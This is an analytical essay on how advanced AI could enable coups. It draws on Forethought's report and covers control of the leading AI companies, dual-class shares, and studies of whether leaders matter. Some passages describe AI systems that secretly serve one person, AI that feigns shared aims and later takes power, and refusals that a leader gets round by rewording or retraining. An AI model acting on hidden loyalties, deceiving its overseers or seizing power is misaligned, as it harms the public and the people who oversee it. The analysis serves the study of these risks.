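Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could make this possible. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. The authors mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots that do physical work. In April 2025 they judged such AI to be far beyond existing systems but plausible within five or ten years. They estimate that a company could run millions or even billions of copies by 2030 if the AI needed no more computing than a human brain.

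Forethought's starting point is close to Hume's. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and a workforce, and those people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has limited what dictators can do. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought identifies three ways AI could weaken these limits.

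AI workers might be openly loyal to one leader. Forethought does not expect this by default, since armies and governments would come under pressure to buy systems that follow the law. But leaders would have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems long before any of them thought of a coup, and in a crisis there might be little time to argue. In one of the report's hypothetical scenarios, an army rushes to deploy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The robots are instructed to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first. This route mostly favours heads of state and military officers. A president is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so it sounds reasonable for him to demand that military systems obey him. A chief executive could make that demand only of AI staff inside the company.

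AI systems might also appear to serve an institution while secretly serving one person. This mostly favours company heads, because their firms make the systems.

The third way is exclusive access to the strongest systems, which could favour both company heads and government leaders. Forethought expects access to become concentrated both across projects and within them. Fewer organisations may be able to compete as costs rise; Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. A government might also merge the leading projects for security. Within each project, fewer people may be allowed to use the most dangerous capabilities, though a chief executive might insist on an exemption to speed up work, and a president might insist on one for national security. If AI systems then take over the research, the researchers who now use the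 best models every day will no longer need access.

These developments could reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to an excellent strategic adviser could ask how to get loyal systems adopted in more places. Forethought adds that a successful plotter could then replace even the allies who helped, which would remove de la Boétie's four or five. A post introducing the report, *AI-enabled coups*, rates the danger as comparable in importance to a takeover by AI systems themselves, and much more neglected.

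The argument assumes a great deal about what AI will be able to do and where institutions will use it, but it does not assume that there is only one leading company or that the country is already badly governed. Open and concealed loyalties matter most once armies and governments rely heavily on AI. Exclusive access could matter sooner, because it does not require the army's help, only that the army fail to respond in time.

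### How many people have to agree

A leader who needs fewer helpers is more likely to get them all to agree. Suppose a plan needs 20 people, each with a 70% chance of agreeing, and each decides independently. The probability that all 20 agree is 0.7^20, or about 0.08%. If AI can do the work of 17 of them, the plan needs only three people, and the probability that all agree rises about 430-fold to 0.7^3, or about 34%, even though nobody has become more willing.

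The result in this example depends heavily on the assumption that people decide independently. People in the same organisation hear the same news and watch one another. Suppose that half the time, perhaps during a war scare, each person is 95% likely to agree, and the rest of the time only 45% likely. The average is still 70%, but all 20 people agree about 18% of the time, because they tend to be willing on the same occasions. If everybody always made the same choice, the plan would have a 70% chance with any number of people, and replacing them with AI would not improve the leader's chances.

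A few employees who are determined to refuse have a different effect. A leader might, for example, pick helpers at random from 100 suitable employees, unable to tell the 95 who would agree to anything from the five who would never agree.

| How people decide | Chance that all 20 agree | Chance that all 3 agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each with a 70% chance | 0.08% | 34% |
| 95% likely half the time, 45% likely otherwise | 18% | 47% |
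| Everybody makes the same choice, with a 70% chance | 70% | 70% |
| 95 of 100 always agree, 5 always refuse | 32% | 86% |

If five in 100 people would refuse to take part, a plan that needs 20 people will probably include at least one refuser, while a plan that needs three probably will not. But if a refuser holds a post the plan cannot do without, the plan fails even if everyone else is loyal. A few refusers in essential posts can therefore be a stronger check than general unease among the staff.

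Real plotters can also ask more people than they need. A leader who approaches 30 people to find 20 helpers has about a 73% chance of success on the original assumptions. But on average nine people will hear the plan and refuse, and any of them could warn somebody. The need for helpers limits a leader partly because people might refuse to do the work and partly because they know about the plan and could reveal it. AI staff would reduce both problems for the leader, unless the AI systems reported the plan themselves.

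The example may exaggerate how many people have to agree in the first place. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to figures that Forethought cites, and some needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene. If a leader needs only a few people to help and the rest to do nothing, AI would reduce the number of recruits by less than the fall from 20 to three suggests.

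### Rivals and governments

An obvious objection is that no one has exclusive access to the best AI. The leading developers compete closely, and when a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), others can run it without the company's permission. An executive's AI strategist is much less dangerous if the opposition, the army and the newspapers have equally good ones. Forethought accepts that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had comparable systems.

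Close competition makes a takeover by one company's head less likely, but how much less depends on how fast AI research accelerates. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the current rate. Published models might not close the gap, because few organisations own the data centres needed to run millions of copies. However, rivals would be speeding up too, and a lead would help a plotter only if he could do something decisive before it ended.

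Governments are a bigger obstacle. They have armies, can seize a data centre, and can put an executive on trial. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds so many factories and robots that it can resist when the government tries to break it up. The government in that scenario waits a surprisingly long time to act, given how easy it would be to notice a company that had raised trillions of dollars and built automated factories across the country.

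States have so far used their power over AI developers sparingly. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June asking developers to let American agencies test their models for 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary. Testing before release also would not cover a model that a company kept for its own use, the situation that worries Forethought most.

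Stronger state action could shift the danger from executives to political leaders. If a government merged the leading AI companies into one national project, no chief executive would have exclusive access to its AI, but the president and a few officials might. The power of states is therefore a good reason to doubt that an executive will overpower a state, but a weaker reason to doubt that any individual will gain that much power, since that individual could be a politician or an executive working with one.

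### Do the staff hold the real power?

*Researchers United*, a Brookings essay by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, disputes the focus on chief executives. He thinks the people who build the models hold more of the power because so few people can do that work. An AI technologist once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but the best researchers receive packages of $5 million a year or more. They have pushed back against military contracts, asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own employer, and left to start competitors. He argues that staff also tend to care more about risks than their bosses do, and have less of their pride and wealth tied to the company's direction.

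This fits the theories well. Losing scarce workers hurts a leader, just as losing members of a small coalition does when a rival needs only a few of them. The essay also explains why an executive may be able to do less than his legal authority suggests.

It also acknowledges limits to this claim. Leaders control the budgets, and training a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A single employee may be unable to stop a release. Some people have resigned after finding they could not change the company's course, and others with similar ideas took their places. Staff power therefore depends on many people acting together, and they may act for reasons other than safety. In 2023, OpenAI staff used this power to bring the chief executive back.

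The essay is also about a period when expertise is scarce, and it predicts that the builders' power will grow with the technology. Forethought expects their power to shrink once AI can do AI research, because the executive will no longer need the 100 people, or their successors. Both accounts attribute researchers' power to their scarce expertise, but they differ on how long it will stay scarce. If AI replaces junior researchers first, the senior ones could become more powerful for a time, since each would direct far more work. The executive would then depend on fewer people, each harder to replace.

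### AI systems that refuse

Replacing people with AI removes a check on leaders only if the AI obeys them. A developer can train a model to decline illegal or harmful requests, including requests for help in seizing power. In principle, an AI workforce could refuse such requests more reliably than a human one, because it would have no income or career to lose.

Forethought recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with power grabs, but gives reasons this may be hard to do well. Executives and presidents have legitimate authority, and most of their orders are lawful. In a constitutional crisis, courts and ministers may disagree about what the law requires. Much of what a power-seeker would want, such as help with lobbying or finding security flaws, looks the same as legitimate work. Companies also make versions of their models for their own staff that have few safeguards, and a chief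 executive may be able to demand one.

Refusals by AI would also be much more closely correlated than refusals by people. If copies of one model replace 17 human helpers, the copies will tend to agree or refuse together, so they count as roughly one additional person in the arithmetic above. With three humans and one model, each 70% likely to agree, the chance of success is about 24%. If the 17 replacements were truly independent systems, it would be back to 0.08%. The strength of the check therefore depends on how many separate decisions the plan needs, which may not increase with the number of copies.

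That decision is also easier to revisit. A leader can reword a request to a model and try again, or have the model retrained, whereas a colonel who refuses will probably remember the first request.

The systems might also obey nobody. A leader could seize power with the help of AI that only pretended to share his aims, and then lose it to the AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which models bargaining between people and increasingly capable AI, finds that a small elite would keep its bargaining power for longer than everyone else if it controlled something the AI needed, such as computing. In that model, the elite benefits even from AI that does not share its values, until the AI is nearly independent. The rest of the population need well-aligned AI much earlier if they also have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. The model is simplified,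 but the result suggests that the people at the top might be the last to notice a problem.

### The 2026 debate about cyber models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It had, for example, found a flaw more than 25 years old in an operating system known for its security. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, an essay posted on a discussion forum the following month, argues that Mythos makes some routes to a coup more plausible because fewer people are needed to cause "targeted disruption". Work that once took a team of specialists might now take one or two people with less training.

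This argument has some merit because hacking is one of the few tasks in Forethought's argument that AI can already do at a high level. But disruption is only part of a coup. Someone who shuts off a capital's telephones for a day still has to get officials to take orders from him. Forethought's route to power through hacking relies on armies having large numbers of fully autonomous weapons, which an intruder could command. Without those weapons, hackers would need soldiers to support them or stay in barracks, even if AI let them work in a smaller team.

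The same models can also help defenders. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic let companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems before others had comparable models. Chatham House also notes that such models could strengthen cyber defence. Whether an attack would need a smaller coalition depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws, and they have a head start only while access to the models remains restricted.

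*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* recognises that the restriction is itself a form of power. By choosing the partners, Anthropic, a private company, decided who could prepare for a new kind of attack and who would have to wait. The author thinks Anthropic behaved responsibly but objects that no public framework governed the choice. This power belongs to the organisation, and would belong to one person only if the chief executive could add or remove partners over colleagues' objections.

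### When one person could match an organisation

According to all the theories, an organisation can do more than its leader mainly because it contains many people, and those people limit the leader because they can refuse. AI that replaced them would give the leader more of the organisation's capacity with fewer of its internal checks. The gap between a person and an organisation would then narrow, but only if the AI could do the work, including any coercion the plan involved, and obeyed one person. Outsiders with comparable power would also have to fail to act in time.

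A company could meet the first two conditions for research and software well before anyone met them for an army. Its chief executive might then be able to decide what to build, and build it, with very few colleagues, but would still depend on electricity suppliers, customers, courts and the police. That executive would be comparable in some respects to an AI company, but nowhere near to a state.

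Automation would also make the choice of executive matter more. Suppose one candidate has a 10% chance of giving some disastrous order and another has a 1% chance. If staff would block 99 such orders out of 100, the chance that the order is carried out is 0.1% under the first candidate and 0.01% under the second, so choosing the second lowers the risk by only 0.09 percentage points. If nobody would block the order, the chances are 10% and 1%, and the same choice lowers the risk by 9 points, a hundred times as much.

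## Who controls the main AI developers on paper

A chief executive with a few colleagues and a million AI workers could still lose his job if somebody had the legal right to dismiss him. At some AI companies outsiders choose the board that holds this right, while at others the chief executive chooses it himself because he casts most of the shareholder votes. Companies that sell shares to the public must describe these arrangements in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

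### Counting companies and counting people

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of every company in a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among four companies scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. Since 2023, a market has counted as highly concentrated under American merger guidelines if it scores more than 1,800.

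The index is calculated from each company's share, regardless of who controls the company. If one person controlled two of the four companies, there would be only three independent decision-makers, and a score that reflected this would be 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750. The standard calculation would still give 2,500 as long as the two companies stayed legally separate. In 1986, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop proposed a modified index that allows for shared ownership, but it also does not measure who makes decisions inside each company. Four companies that were each under one person's unchecked control would get the same score as four companies with watchful boards and thousands of shareholders.

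Elon Musk was already in charge of xAI, X and SpaceX when they combined into one company. xAI, an AI developer, bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, a rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its shares went on sale, accounts for both purchases as deals between companies under common control.

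### What ten votes a share can do

In an ordinary company a shareholder needs more than half of the shares to be sure of winning every vote. Dual-class shares lower that figure a great deal. Suppose a founder owns a fraction b of all the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else has one vote a share. For each share in the company the founder casts 10b votes and the others cast 1 − b, so the founder's part of the total is

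10b / (10b + 1 − b) = 10b / (1 + 9b).

This is more than half once b is greater than 1/11, or about 9.1%.

| Founder's share of the company | Founder's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| 2% | 17% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 9.1% | 50% |
| 13% | 60% |
| 20% | 71% |

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has about 60% of the company's votes, according to Benzinga. He owns roughly 13% of the company.

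Founders can also sell a lot of stock before they lose control. A founder who sold half of a 20% stake would still have 53% of the votes. Ten-vote shares normally turn into one-vote shares when their owner sells them, so a founder who keeps his shares gains a larger portion of the votes if early investors and employees sell theirs.

Some companies also issue shares with no votes, which lowers the threshold further. If half of a company's shares had no votes, the founder in the example would need only 4.5% of the company for a majority of the votes.

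Dual-class share structures are becoming more common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among the technology companies, 15 out of 31 did.

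### Why 50.1% is as good as 100%

A shareholder's power to decide votes can be much larger or smaller than their percentage stake. In 1965, the lawyer John Banzhaf published a way to measure this power. A voter is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without them. A voter's Banzhaf index is the number of possible winning coalitions in which they are critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all voters.

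Banzhaf applied this to Nassau County in New York, whose six supervisors had different numbers of votes. One had 21 of the 115 votes but was never critical, because every combination of the others either won without his votes or still lost with them.

Suppose one shareholder in a company has 40% of the votes and three others have 20% each. The large shareholder is critical in six coalitions and each small one in two, so the large one has half of the power. If that shareholder's votes rise to 50.1%, every winning coalition has to include them and nobody else is critical, so their index is 100% and everybody else's is zero.

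This applies to votes that need only a simple majority, such as most elections of directors. Some decisions need a two-thirds majority or the separate consent of one class of shareholders, so a minority may be able to block them. Shareholders don't vote on most of what a company does. For example, a board can approve a new data centre, and a chief executive can release a model, without asking them. But a person who can replace the directors has a strong influence on what the board approves.

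### Musk at SpaceX

SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq exchange in 2026. Its publicly available class A shares carry one vote each, and its class B shares carry ten. Musk is the chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. SpaceX warned investors that he would be able to control the outcome of anything that needs shareholders' approval. The June version of its filing leaves his exact percentages blank because the company had not yet set the offering's price or size.

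Class B shareholders alone elect a majority of the board, so Musk chooses those directors as long as he has most of the class B votes. All shareholders together elect the rest, and he chooses those too as long as he has most of the combined votes.

The separate class B election would protect his control if he sold stock. If he held every class B share but sold until those shares made up only 5% of the company, he would have 34% of the combined votes. Other shareholders could then outvote him for the minority of board seats, but he would still choose the majority and so decide who was chief executive.

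SpaceX is a Texas company, and under Texas law, when one class of shareholders elects certain directors, only that class can vote to remove them. Class A shareholders therefore could not remove the majority of SpaceX's board even if all of them wanted to. Musk could lose his post against his will only if directors he had chosen voted against him before he replaced them.

Shareholders could still go to court, but the 2025 Texas law that Renta criticised lets a listed company require anyone who sues on its behalf to own up to 3% of its shares. Tesla, which Musk also runs, set its minimum at 3% soon after the law passed. In a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion of stock, which very few investors own. Richard Tornetta had nine shares when he challenged Musk's 2018 pay package, while Tesla was still a Delaware company.

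### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Its structure is more complicated than that of SpaceX, because it gives different people power over different votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

- Class A, which the public can buy, has one vote a share.
- Class N has no votes except where the law requires them. Its holders are mainly business partners.
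- Class F is the single share that carries the seven co-founders' 50.1% of general votes. They hold it through a company called Founder LLC.
- Class T is the single share through which the independent trust elects and removes most of the directors.
- Class E belongs to employees other than the co-founders and votes only on certain limited matters.

The class F share has no claim on profits, and its votes always adjust to 50.1% of the total, so Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. Each founder also has 1.6% of the votes through their own class A shares, as Financial Express calculates from the prospectus. If all seven voted together, they would have about 61% of the votes.

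Anthropic's seven founders own much less of the company than that, about a tenth between them. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund. Each founder has about 240 million shares, so each owns about 1.4%. Each has promised to give away 80% of their stock, but they would keep their part in the class F vote. Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98% and still keep it.

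Press reports differ on how many shares Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held before the listing, giving either 240.6 million or 245.3 million. The larger figure includes 4.6 million shares that charitable funds own but he can vote.

Unlike Musk or Zuckerberg, Amodei cannot win a shareholder vote alone. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 but isn't one of the seven. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as the class A votes.

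The Banzhaf method gives a rough idea of Amodei's power inside the group. If the six others each voted yes or no at random, his vote would decide the outcome only when they split three to three, or 31% of the time. If he and his sister Daniela, the company's president, always voted the same way, their joint vote would decide the outcome 63% of the time. The filings contain no evidence that they have agreed to do so. The founders' votes are formally equal, but the others all work at a company Amodei runs, which might make it awkward to vote against him.

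The group could also shrink. Class F survives as long as at least three founders remain, so with three left, any two could direct 50.1% of the votes. If the number stays below three for 90 days in a row, a further period of 450 days begins, after which the company takes the share back without paying for it, about 18 months in total, according to Libnanews.

### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors but has no vote on most other matters. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the board had seven seats before the listing. The trust filled four, holders of common stock chose the two Amodeis, and investors with preferred stock chose one director. After the listing, the class F share gives the founders control of elections to the seats that the trust does not fill.

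On paper, the trust's four directors could dismiss Amodei even if the other three supported him. But in October one of the four seats was vacant, and the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break ties. Unless that rule excluded votes about his own job, Amodei could have decided a three-three vote in his favour, and the trust's directors could not have removed him on their own until the trust filled the vacant seat.

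The trust is supposed to have five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October it had four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

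The trustees' expertise in AI matters because they have to judge when a chief executive has taken too much risk. But they appoint directors rather than review models, so a trust with little expertise could still do its job well if it picked directors who had it. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard.

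Others can overrule the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such provision in the charter that applied before the listing, and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz reads the new structure as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree.

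If that is right, the trust is a strong check on a chief executive who has lost the support of his co-founders or staff, but a weaker check on a popular one. Employees might be reluctant to remove a safeguard that helped draw many of them to the company. But they also own stock, and could side with management if the trust's directors held back a profitable model.

Nasdaq treats both Anthropic and SpaceX as "controlled companies", which excuses them from some rules about independent directors. SpaceX said it intended to use these exemptions. Anthropic uses one to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, though most of its board and all members of its audit and pay committees are independent.

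The trust could outlast the founders because its class T share has no expiry date. Once class F has gone, the trust would still elect most of the board, and the public's class A shares would elect the rest. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Anthropic has also planned for the class T share ending up with someone who is not committed to its mission. In that case, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

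### Meta and Alphabet

Meta is the simplest case. Zuckerberg's votes are enough to elect every director, and he is both chairman and chief executive. The board can dismiss him, but he could then replace the directors. He would keep his votes if he lost the job, because they come with his shares. In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, proposed an amendment that would have ended his extra votes if he left the company's leadership. The amendment was part of a plan to issue non-voting stock so that he could give away shares and stay in control. Some shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before the trial.

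Facebook's 2012 prospectus warned that if Mark Zuckerberg still controlled the company when he died, control might pass to a successor he had named. That successor could be someone no board had ever assessed.

At Alphabet, the parent of Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little over half of the votes, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. Both are directors, but neither is an executive. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has well under 1% of the votes, and Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, works under Pichai. OpenAI's founders feared in 2015 that Hassabis might become a dictator, but his employer could have dismissed him.

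Page and Brin have a majority of the votes only when they vote together. According to Google's 2004 prospectus, when either founder died, his ten-vote shares would become one-vote shares, or would do so nine months later if he had left his voting rights to the other. If the two hold about the same number of shares, the survivor would then have roughly a third of the votes, far more than any other shareholder, but the others together could outvote him.

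### OpenAI and Microsoft

In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation. At the time, the foundation owned about 26% of the new company, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. The foundation controls the company through a special right to appoint its directors and replace them at any time, which does not depend on its 26% stake.

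Sam Altman received no shares in the reorganisation. On paper he therefore has much less power than Musk would have had under the terms Musk sought from OpenAI in 2017. The directors can dismiss Altman, as they did in 2023, and he has no block of votes to replace them.

But the foundation is not very independent of the company. At the time of the reorganisation, all but one of its directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. To replace the company's directors, the foundation would first have had to replace most of its own. Nonprofits have no shareholders, so their directors choose their own successors. The one foundation director who was not on the company's board was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the foundation's safety and security committee. Under OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general of Delaware, this committee can stop the release of a model. This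 is one of the few checks at the six companies that apply directly to decisions that could cause a disaster.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. OpenAI's directors then had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, while Anthropic's had to weigh shareholders' interests against the company's public purpose. This may make a sudden dismissal less likely at Anthropic, but not impossible, and Anthropic's trust would be a weak check if it could never cause such an upheaval.

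Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. Each share has one vote, shareholders elect the whole board every year, and no investor owns much more than a tenth of the stock. Satya Nadella, its chairman and chief executive, owns far less than 1%, so he depends on the board much more than Zuckerberg does. The largest shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which own shares in thousands of companies and seldom try to replace a chief executive. Berle and Means described this kind of dispersed ownership in 1932.

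### Removal, votes and succession

The table shows what would happen under each company's formal rules if someone tried to remove the chief executive or if he chose to leave.

| Company and chief executive | Who can remove him | Who can outvote him among shareholders | After his death or departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, including xAI (Musk) | The board, but he elects most of it | Nobody, while he has most of the votes | His votes come with his shares, so leaving the job does not end them; after his death, control depends on who may inherit class B stock |
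| Anthropic (Dario Amodei) | The board, most of which the trust elects | Any four of the other six founders, on general matters | The remaining founders keep 50.1% of the votes until fewer than three are left |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | The board, but he can elect all of it | Nobody | He keeps his votes if he leaves the job; after his death they could go to a successor he has named |
| Alphabet (Pichai) | The board | Page and Brin together | Nothing changes when Pichai leaves; a founder's death would end the pair's majority |
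| OpenAI (Altman) | The company's board, which the foundation appoints | The foundation, in choosing directors | No voting power leaves with him |
| Microsoft (Nadella) | The board | Other shareholders, if enough of them agree | No significant voting power leaves with him |

Three of these chief executives have no large block of votes, and a fourth shares one with six colleagues. Only Musk and Zuckerberg can each decide alone who sits on the board that supervises him. A successor at either company who took over the job but not the shares would work under a controlling shareholder, possibly their predecessor.

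Concentrated votes do not always make the chief executive more powerful. At Alphabet, Page and Brin could keep Pichai in his job or dismiss him, even if every other investor disagreed. Two people can therefore decide who runs one of the world's leading AI developers, and an assessment that looked only at its executives would miss them.

### The case for founder control

Founders usually say that they need extra votes to pursue long-term aims. Page and Brin wrote to investors in 2004 that their structure would make it harder for outsiders to take over or influence Google, and that buyers of the stock were betting on the two of them. They compared Google to the companies that owned the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, whose dual-class shares had let them concentrate on serious journalism regardless of quarterly results. Anthropic argues similarly. In its filing, described in The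 Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, it calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that it may make decisions that are bad for its share price.

This argument applies more strongly to AI companies than to most others. Suppose a developer wants to delay a model for six months to test it, at a cost of $10 billion in revenue. Shareholders who could vote out the directors might do so, while founders with a secure majority of the votes can accept the loss.

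Investors who bought into dual-class technology companies have also done well on average. Since 1980, these companies' shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over the first three years after listing, according to figures from Ritter that Lichtenberg reports. Technology companies with a single class of stock trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference. Investors want stock in the most promising companies anyway, so the founders of those companies are in the best position to insist on extra votes.

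Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, is the best-known critic of permanent dual-class stock. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), he and Kobi Kastiel accept that a founder may be the best person to lead a company when it lists, but they object to making the founder's control permanent. The founder's advantage is likely to fade as the founder ages and the technology changes, and other shareholders cannot vote the founder out. They propose that the extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

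A founder's incentives also get worse as he sells stock. If he owns 5% of a company, a decision that costs the company $1 billion costs him only $50 million. He gains if the decision brings him anything worth more than that, perhaps a favourable deal with another of his businesses. A founder with half the stock would lose $500 million, so he would have more reason to be careful.

The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association whose members include many public pension funds, made a similar demand in 2018. It asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require companies to end unequal voting rights within seven years of listing. Neither exchange has adopted such a rule. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found some support for the idea in their research, which showed that dual-class companies tend to be worth more than similar single-class companies at first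 but lose this advantage within about a decade.

At Meta, other shareholders have repeatedly tried to limit Zuckerberg's power. In 2019, investors including public pension funds proposed replacing him as chair of the board. About 68% of the votes not held by insiders were in favour, according to the investor group Open MIC, but the proposal failed because Zuckerberg voted against it. Activist shareholders also raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety, The Straits Times reports. Shareholders with more power might have made Meta act sooner, though most of them also profited from the products.

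Anthropic's founders have answered only part of this criticism. Their votes end when enough founders leave, not after a fixed number of years, so the arrangement could last for decades. Giving away most of their stock will also widen the gap between what they own and what they control. By Bebchuk's reasoning, this gap is dangerous because the founders would lose less money if the company did badly. But someone who worries that profit will make AI developers reckless might prefer founders with little money at stake.

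Bebchuk and the pension funds want to protect shareholders, while concerns about power concentration are mainly about everyone else. Equal voting rights would let investors punish a founder for being cautious as well as for being reckless. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation are meant to give some control to people who are not supposed to care mainly about returns, but the public does not choose those people either.

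### Control that does not appear in the filings

Some of the most important documents on formal control are private, such as Anthropic's trust agreement and its contracts with early investors. Even the full set of documents would not show whether a board had ever refused its chief executive anything, or whether directors would dare to use their powers.

Some of those with practical control have no votes. Amazon and Google hold non-voting class N shares in Anthropic, so they cannot elect directors, but both supply it with computing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, against about $131 billion of cash on hand. Anthropic could not easily train its next model if the two suppliers refused to provide the chips, and each founder would have to consider that before voting.

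## Statistical studies of how much one leader matters

Mark Zuckerberg can get his way at Meta because he holds a majority of the votes, but someone else with the same votes might have made the same decisions. Researchers have studied how much the choice of leader matters by comparing hundreds of countries and companies before and after a new person took charge.

### Why a change of leader proves little

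Countries and companies seldom change leaders at random. American presidents are less likely to win re-election during recessions, and coups are less likely when the economy is growing well, according to the overview *National Leadership and Economic Growth*. A board may dismiss a chief executive after a terrible year. Because that year was partly bad luck, the next will usually be better whoever is in charge, but the new chief executive will get the credit.

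Boards also hire chief executives to carry out existing plans. Directors who want to buy up competitors will look for someone with experience of acquisitions. When the acquisitions follow, the new chief executive appears to have caused them.

Researchers get around this by looking for events unrelated to how the country or company was doing, such as a heart attack, a plane crash or a bomb that went off a few minutes late.

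### National leaders who died in office

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) covers 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. Jones and Olken excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since an assassination may be a reaction to a country's troubles, and were able to measure how growth changed around 57 of the other 77 deaths. Those 57 leaders were about eight years older than the typical leader but otherwise similar.

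For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in income per person over the five years before with the five years after. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986. In many other countries growth hardly changed. Across all the deaths, growth neither rose nor fell on average, as would be expected if good and bad leaders are equally likely to die in office. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether the changes after a death were unusually large in either direction.

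If leaders made no difference, the change in growth would be pure noise, with a variance of 2σ²/T, where σ is the usual year-to-year variation in growth and T is the number of years on each side of the death. Differences between leaders would add 2θ²(1 − ρ) to this. Here θ is the extra annual growth under a leader one standard deviation better than average, and ρ is the correlation between successive leaders. If J is the ratio of the actual variance to the noise, then

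θ² = σ²(J − 1) / (T(1 − ρ)).

Jones and Olken found that when leaders died in office of natural causes or in accidents, the variance of the resulting changes in economic growth was 1.31 times what it would be if leaders had no effect. Suppose that annual growth has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, that growth is averaged over the five years before and after each death, and that the quality of successive leaders is uncorrelated. The ratio then implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. After a decade, a country with such a leader would be roughly 16% richer than it would have been under an average one.

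The effect came from the autocracies, where θ was about 2.1 points. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest for those who ruled without political parties or a legislature.

Jones and Olken got similar results when they ignored up to two further years after each death, which would remove any short-lived disruption that a sudden death could have caused whoever took over. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, avoided the problem by using a method that doesn't rely on deaths. They measured how much of the variation in growth between 1876 and 2010 the identities of national leaders seemed to explain. Then they shuffled the order of each country's leaders 1,000 times, keeping each leader's time in office the same length, and repeated the measurement each time. Only three of the shuffled histories fitted the growth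 figures better than the real one.

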